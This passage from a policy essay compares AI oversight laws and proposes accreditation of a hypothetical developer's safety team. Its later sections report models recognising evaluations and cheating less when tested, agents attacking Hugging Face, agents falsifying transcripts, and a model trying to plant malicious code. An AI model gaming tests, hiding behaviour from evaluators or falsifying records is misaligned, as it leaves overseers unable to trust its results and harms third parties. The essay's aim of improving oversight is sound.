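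However, the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Without this protection, a small organization might refuse the work because one mistake could cost it billions of dollars. But the protection would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for bad work. If only two or three IVOs existed, the government might hesitate to close one, just as the FAA could not easily do without Boeing's unit. The bill would at least require annual reports on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are.

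An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The NRC's power to shut down plants backed up INPO in a similar way. The Illinois act includes no comparable power.

Officials could raise the bill's size and computing thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a smaller company train a dangerous model cheaply, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

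### Europe's rules on staff and quality systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to regulating what a company's staff know. Article 4 required companies that develop or use AI systems to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy". A bank using an AI system to assess loan applications would have to teach its staff what the system can get wrong. But the article didn't call for an exam or an outside check. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving much of this duty from companies to governments, so the article may now be weaker.

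The act also requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system, much as drug makers do. For many high-risk systems, the developer checks its own compliance. The Commission's 2025 proposal would also delay the high-risk rules.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and can use a voluntary code of practice to show they meet them. Developers who sign the code, published in July 2025, commit to writing a safety framework, evaluating their models and, with some exceptions, bringing in independent evaluators. The act also lets the Commission evaluate these models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on an auditor chosen by the developer.

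### Paperwork, models or people?

Most of these measures involve checking documents, and some also allow outsiders to test models. None includes an independent test of whether the developer's safety staff are competent.

| Measure | Paperwork | Models | Staff competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Companies publish frameworks and reports, with no required audit | Companies describe their own assessments | Not checked |
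| Illinois | Annual audit from 2028 | Checked mainly through the company's records | Not checked, apart from the authority of senior staff |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary under these laws | Voluntary | Not checked |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Annual audit | The largest developers' IVOs could test them | IVOs could question staff, but there is no required test |
| EU AI Act | Quality system for high-risk systems | Developers test them; the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Literacy duty without an outside exam |

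A lawmaker could defend leaving competence out by arguing that an evaluator can test an AI model before its release, whereas an engineer's future judgment is hard to test. If the model passes, its developers' competence may not seem to matter.

That argument is weaker because the tests are incomplete. An outside evaluator can repeat the company's tests and still miss a danger that everyone overlooked. Somebody at the company has to decide which dangers to test for, notice when a reassuring result comes from a badly designed test, and know when to stop a release.

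### Rival ways to organize the checking

These laws mostly let the developer choose its own checker. Other proposals would change the checker's incentives or have the government do the most important checks.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each developer to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, which could help if the government can't hire enough experts or update its rules quickly. The FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs are a limited version of this idea.

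Developers might shop for the most lenient private regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government supervise these regulators and take away the licences of those that failed to do their job. But AI catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are good. The government would need another test, such as giving each regulator a model with hidden dangerous behaviour, like the drug company manager's planted samples, and seeing which ones find it.

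Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary scheme in 2025 that would give developers some protection from lawsuits if an authorized private body certified them. An early version of SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

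Supporters see lawsuits as a slow and unpredictable way to decide how careful a developer must be. A certificate would tell companies in advance what they had to do, and the legal protection would give them a reason to join. But that protection would also cover a careless company that had found a lenient certifier. Under the early version of SB 813, an injured person could still have challenged the presumption, but much of the evidence she needed would be inside the company. The more cautious final law treats an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not let it decide the case.

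Finance offers a model for a compulsory industry body. American stockbrokers generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules, inspects its members and fines them. The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A similar body for AI could draw on the industry's knowledge, and companies couldn't refuse to join it, whereas some new reactor developers have declined to join INPO.

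The largest developers might use such a body to write rules that suited them and burdened newcomers. A government agency supervising the body could reject those rules, but it would need its own experts, and once it had them it might be able to do some of the checking itself. FINRA can punish any one of its members because it has thousands of them, but an AI body might depend on five or six companies for most of its money and expertise.

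In 2024, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They cited the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying developers' claims. They thought private auditors under public oversight could review governance and security and run simpler tests of models.

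A public body would avoid having auditors compete to please developers, but it would have to compete with developers for staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people, and the FAA and the FDA have struggled to keep enough specialists. But there are far fewer frontier developers than drug factories, so a government could start with the most dangerous capabilities and leave routine audits to others.

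Another option is to require developers to carry insurance and let the insurer choose and pay the inspectors. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to want an honest report, unlike an auditor who wants the developer to hire them again.

This incentive ends at the limit of the policy. If an insurer covers $1 billion and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer pays for only 2 percent of the harm. Insurers also have little past data for setting prices. American nuclear law deals with part of the problem by making reactor owners share any costs of a major accident that exceed the plant's own insurance. If AI developers had to do the same, each would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. They might also be tempted to hide one another's problems, so a regulator would still need its own source of information.

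### What the developers want

Some developers have asked for stricter rules than most states have adopted. In 2024, Anthropic wanted to develop outside testing gradually. In June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modelled on those of agencies such as the FAA. Under his proposal, independent experts would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

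The FAA is an awkward model because of how it certified the 737 MAX. The comparison supports giving the government power to stop a release, but that power is useful only if officials understand the product well enough to know when to use it.

Anthropic also published a more detailed framework for independent evaluators. They would see the developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish their own review. They could not disclose confidential information, but could otherwise criticize the report or the company's conduct freely. Illinois, by contrast, leaves the developer to redact and publish the audit. Under Anthropic's plan, the developer would still choose its evaluator, so the evaluator could lose a client by being too critical.

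OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, but called California's new laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. Large developers could benefit from a federal requirement, because one federal rule would be easier to follow than several state rules, and they can afford assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But several technology trade associations opposed a version of SB 813 that included the standards commission, even though that version, too, did not require developers to hire an IVO.

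## What an accredited safety program at an AI developer would need

None of the new AI laws requires an independent test of whether a developer's safety staff are good at their jobs. Larch, a hypothetical company that trains frontier models, illustrates what such a requirement might involve. Its team of 40 evaluators tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and advises the chief executive on whether to release it. Larch asks an accreditor to approve the team's program.

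Boeing's unit makes findings that the FAA would otherwise make. Larch already decides for itself when to release a model, so accreditation would add a check without giving the company new authority. That would change if lawmakers offered accredited companies lighter rules or protection from lawsuits.

### The standard and the people who must meet it

The accreditor would start from the evaluators' job, as nuclear plants do when they design training. An evaluator must choose which dangers to test for, build the tests, recognize when a bad test has produced a reassuring result, and advise against a release when the evidence is too weak. The accreditor would publish these competencies before visiting Larch. The FDA's precertification pilot began its appraisals without criteria, and the results were too vague to use, which is good evidence for writing the criteria first. The evidence for the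 nuclear method is weaker, because nobody has isolated its effect on safety.

Larch would fill four named roles. A head of program is responsible for the whole program. A lead evaluator signs each conclusion about a model. A reviewer who took no part in the tests looks for mistakes in them. An internal auditor checks whether the team follows its program and reports to the board. British Columbia's engineering employers have a similar head of program, but the regulator has published no evidence on whether this improves decisions, so the choice rests mostly on common sense.

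Each evaluator would take a practical exam that Larch doesn't write or mark. The examiners might give her a model with a hidden dangerous behavior and a test report with a planted mistake, then see whether she finds both. Planting the faults means the examiners know the right answers. The idea of planting them comes from one drug company manager's story about understrength samples. The record of doctors and reactor operators gives limited support for using outside exams.

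### Records and the right to object

For each release, the team would write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which it holds. In its example, the developer argues that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

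Larch could never confirm an annual risk as low as one in ten million by watching the model in use, because that would take about 30 million years without a disaster (3 divided by the annual risk). Larch has to base its safety case on something it can test, for example that the model isn't capable enough to help with an attack. The reviewer can then challenge that argument.

A safety case must also explain why following the company's framework makes the model safe, whereas Illinois's auditors only have to check whether the company followed it. But critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and hard to review. Most practitioners consider them effective, according to Buhl and colleagues, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

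Before Larch trains a model, the evaluators should also record what they expect it to be able to do. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests using such predictions to judge models, since a model that does more than its developers expected deserves extra caution. After several models, the accreditor could also see which evaluators predict well.

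An evaluator who thinks a release is dangerous could go to the board, and then to the government, without a manager's permission. Product managers would have no say over her pay or promotion. The accreditor would have to answer her complaint before the release, or within ten days if the model was already in use. The pressure on Boeing's unit members is strong evidence that evaluators need protection. The evidence that these remedies would work is weaker, since Boeing's managers could still punish unit members after the company separated them from its design engineers.

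### Repeating the tests

Suppose Larch releases three major models a year and reaches about 100 conclusions about what they can do. The accreditor's staff would repeat a random sample of the tests on the models themselves, without seeing Larch's results. Gujarat's 20 percent would be too small. If five of the 100 conclusions were unsound, the staff would have to repeat the tests behind 45 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one unsound conclusion. The accreditor should also examine all three release recommendations, because there are too few to sample.

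The accreditor would assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. Two audit teams would alternate, because FDA device inspections became worse at predicting recalls when the same investigator kept returning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

These choices have the strongest evidence in the design because the Gujarat experiment that tested them was randomized. But it tested them as a package, so Larch's accreditor shouldn't expect the full benefit from adopting only one. Assigning auditors randomly would achieve less if only two or three organizations could do the audits. With five developers, each would provide about a fifth of the fund, so the law should fix the fees to stop a developer from threatening to withhold them.

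### Renewal, penalties and a replacement team

Nuclear plants renew their accreditation every six years. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an AI developer on the same six-year cycle would release about 20 models between renewals.

Some of the accreditor's approvals would need renewing sooner than others. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, findings about security and monitoring more slowly, and findings about who has authority to stop a release slowest. Larch would therefore renew its program every year, but each conclusion about a model would lapse as soon as Larch changed the model enough to affect that conclusion. The study of drug plants supports frequent checks, since quality routines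 got worse between inspections, but it can't show that one year is the right interval for an AI company.

Penalties should be small enough at first that the accreditor will really use them:

| What the accreditor finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| A fault that could not change a conclusion about danger | Larch corrects it within 30 days |
| A fault that could change one | The accreditor publishes the finding, and outsiders repeat the test before the next release |
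| The same fault again, or pressure on an evaluator | An outsider signs the team's conclusions about that kind of danger |
| False records or deliberate concealment | Larch loses its accreditation, and needs the government's approval for each new release |

The FAA took back the functions it had delegated to Boeing one at a time, whereas hospital and nuclear accreditors have hardly ever withdrawn accreditation entirely. The Gujarat study gives some support for using penalties that firms expect to face, though the researchers did not randomize the penalties. The measure in the last row of the table would require a new law, because a private accreditor can't stop a release.

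If Larch lost its accreditation, someone else would have to take responsibility for testing its models. The FAA had too few people to take on that responsibility for Boeing's design work. Larch's accreditor should therefore arrange a reserve team before it accredits anyone. The team could be a few outsiders who direct Larch's 40 evaluators and sign their conclusions. Larch's competitors could not supply the team, but a public one is at least possible, since Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already tests some models before release.

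### What developers do now

Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies. The auditors work for the company but report to its board, and can usually see more than an outsider. Gomez and colleagues favor having an employee of the AI developer lead the audits and hire outside specialists. The EU's code of practice asks developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages the largest risks properly, but lets them decide how.

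As of December 2025, the outside checks that AI developers arranged were mostly security certifications and tests of particular capabilities. Gomez and colleagues found "little evidence" that anyone independently checked how the companies governed themselves or whether they followed their safety frameworks. Internal auditors might fill that gap, but they may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founder. Internal bodies may also be slow to act, since hospitals' education committees seldom seem to have acted on weak residency programs before the accreditor did.

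In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI risks, more access to private information and more editorial freedom than it had in its earlier work, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies took part voluntarily.

Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. At the second level, auditors need more private information and rely less on the company's word. Larch's back-checks would need roughly this level. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Even a good accreditor would therefore have to take some of Larch's records on trust, as the FDA did with Ranbaxy's.

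### When peers are rivals

Doctors and engineers can judge each other's programs partly because there are many of them. Almost everyone in the AI industry who is qualified to judge Larch's program works for one of a few competitors. An evaluator from a competitor could learn Larch's secrets or delay its next model. She might also go easy on Larch because its staff will soon judge her own company.

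Utilities in INPO had less of this problem because they mostly served separate areas. AI developers share the utilities' fear that one company's disaster would bring trouble for all of them, so peer pressure might still have some effect. But no current employee of a developer should vote on a competitor's accreditation. This rule would be stricter than INPO's, which allows a minority of voters to come from the utilities, and it would leave the accreditor with a small pool of academics, former employees and independent testers to choose from.

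### What would the exam cover?

AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the large body of medical knowledge, mostly agreed on by specialists, that a doctor's board exam draws on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5 percent of the studies referred to an established standard, and more than half did not specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits were still concepts or proposals.

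Writing a detailed standard now could make things worse. Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards for AI audits soon become outdated and that inconsistent ones do harm. They propose a permanent board to keep revising the methods. Larch would also have to update its training whenever the board changed the standard, to avoid what happened in South Africa, where engineering mentors were still training candidates for an assessment that no longer existed.

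Practical problems would suit the exam better than questions about accepted methods, because examiners could replace the problems every few months. An evaluator who can't find an error planted in a test report probably shouldn't sign test reports. But examiners can only plant dangers that somebody has already thought of, so passing would be little evidence of how she would handle a new one.

### Models that recognize a test

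A competent evaluator can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when tested. The FDA has a similar problem when foreign factories get advance notice of inspections, but it can send inspectors unannounced. Unannounced tests may not solve the problem for AI, because a model could recognize a test from the task itself.

In 96 percent of AISI's pre-release test runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that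 some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

A model can suspect a test without changing what it does, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how often results were wrong. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring that. In 43 percent of transcripts, the audit linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

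*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. An accreditor that saw only the labeled test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating almost fivefold. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

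OpenAI's researchers found an error in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it a false one moved its results in opposite directions. This may partly explain peralice's finding, since peralice's prompt also revealed that the test was about behavior.

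Larch's accreditor therefore couldn't correct test scores by a fixed amount, because the scores might be too high or too low. It could run each test with several different cues about the test's purpose and distrust any result that changed with the cues. It could also require Larch to compare test results with samples of real use, which OpenAI has started to do. But much of that comparison is only possible once people are using the model, so Larch would have to release models in stages for the results to prevent much harm.

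### Learning from the incidents of 2026

Incidents also provide evidence of outcomes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its findings in August, alongside reports from two independent research organizations, but left some matters undisclosed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

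Some of the tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible to complete as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. AISI once made a similar mistake with a misconfigured test, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. An accreditor could make it a specific competency for evaluators to check that a test can be solved before running it, and to contain the model safely in case the test turns out to be impossible.

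Government testers make serious mistakes too. During AISI's security tests in July 2026, models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into someone else's software. AISI reported no real-world harm, published an account of the incidents and strengthened its security (AISI 2026). If a body like AISI supplied Larch's reserve team, somebody would have to check that team as well.

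The accreditor should penalize Larch for incidents it failed to report, not for the number it reports. Incident counts are a poor measure of Larch's program because a company that looks harder finds more incidents, just as workplaces may log more injuries after an inspection without becoming more dangerous. METR wants developers to log incidents routinely and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

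METR's investigation also shows how much such outsiders can depend on the company. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says it noted any important omissions. The investigators worried that a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR admits that this worry affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

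OpenAI cooperated well when METR pointed out gaps in the data, inviting the team back twice and providing more. But the investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. As a condition of accreditation, Larch should have to admit investigators chosen by the accreditor and let them return to check whether its fixes worked.

### When AI systems do the checking

METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them extremely long, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that researchers were sometimes slow to notice. They also ran on one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called this unacceptable if models are scheming together. METR replies, in effect, that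 people could not have read that much material in the time available.

The records also needed checking. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small and obvious. People falsified the test records at Ranbaxy, but at an AI developer the system under test might do it.

Developers have the same problem in their everyday work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those models. If Larch did this, its program could fail even if every evaluator passed her exam, because software that nobody had examined would do much of the work she signed.

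The accreditor would therefore have to assess Larch's AI checkers as well as its staff. It could plant faults in test reports and count how many the AI checkers caught, then repeat this whenever Larch changed the underlying model. It could also require Larch to use a different model from the one under test and to have people recheck a random sample of the results. A good score on planted faults would still be weaker evidence for an AI checker than for a person, since the AI checker might detect that the faults were planted.

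### Is it too early?

One view is that accreditation would do harm at this stage. If accreditors can't yet tell a good testing program from a bad one, their approval will mislead customers, insurers and lawmakers. Chemical companies had all the required practices certified with no discernible effect on their emissions. Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged officials and companies to follow formal procedures while overlooking awkward safety problems, according to research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). Accreditation would also take up the time of evaluators, who are already scarce.

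The opposing view is that waiting leaves developers to assess themselves while their models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues think the lack of outside scrutiny is becoming untenable, and they want to start with the modest audits that are possible now. Methods may also improve faster if people use them. AISI's findings add some urgency, because even if a model is easy to oversee today, its successor may not be.

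As the critics say, nobody should rely on an accreditation like Larch's yet, so it shouldn't yet bring rewards such as legal protection or lighter review. But the back-checks and exams needn't wait, because a failed back-check would be useful even if a pass meant little. Customers might still treat accreditation as proof of safety, so the accreditor could publish its findings during a trial period without issuing a certificate.

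The NRC ran a two-year trial of INPO's accreditation in the 1980s. A similar trial for AI developers should have a pass mark set in advance. For example, accredited teams might have to catch at least 90 percent of planted faults, and independent testers might have to confirm nearly all of their conclusions. If the teams fell short, the government would have a clear reason to end the trial or keep testing the models itself.
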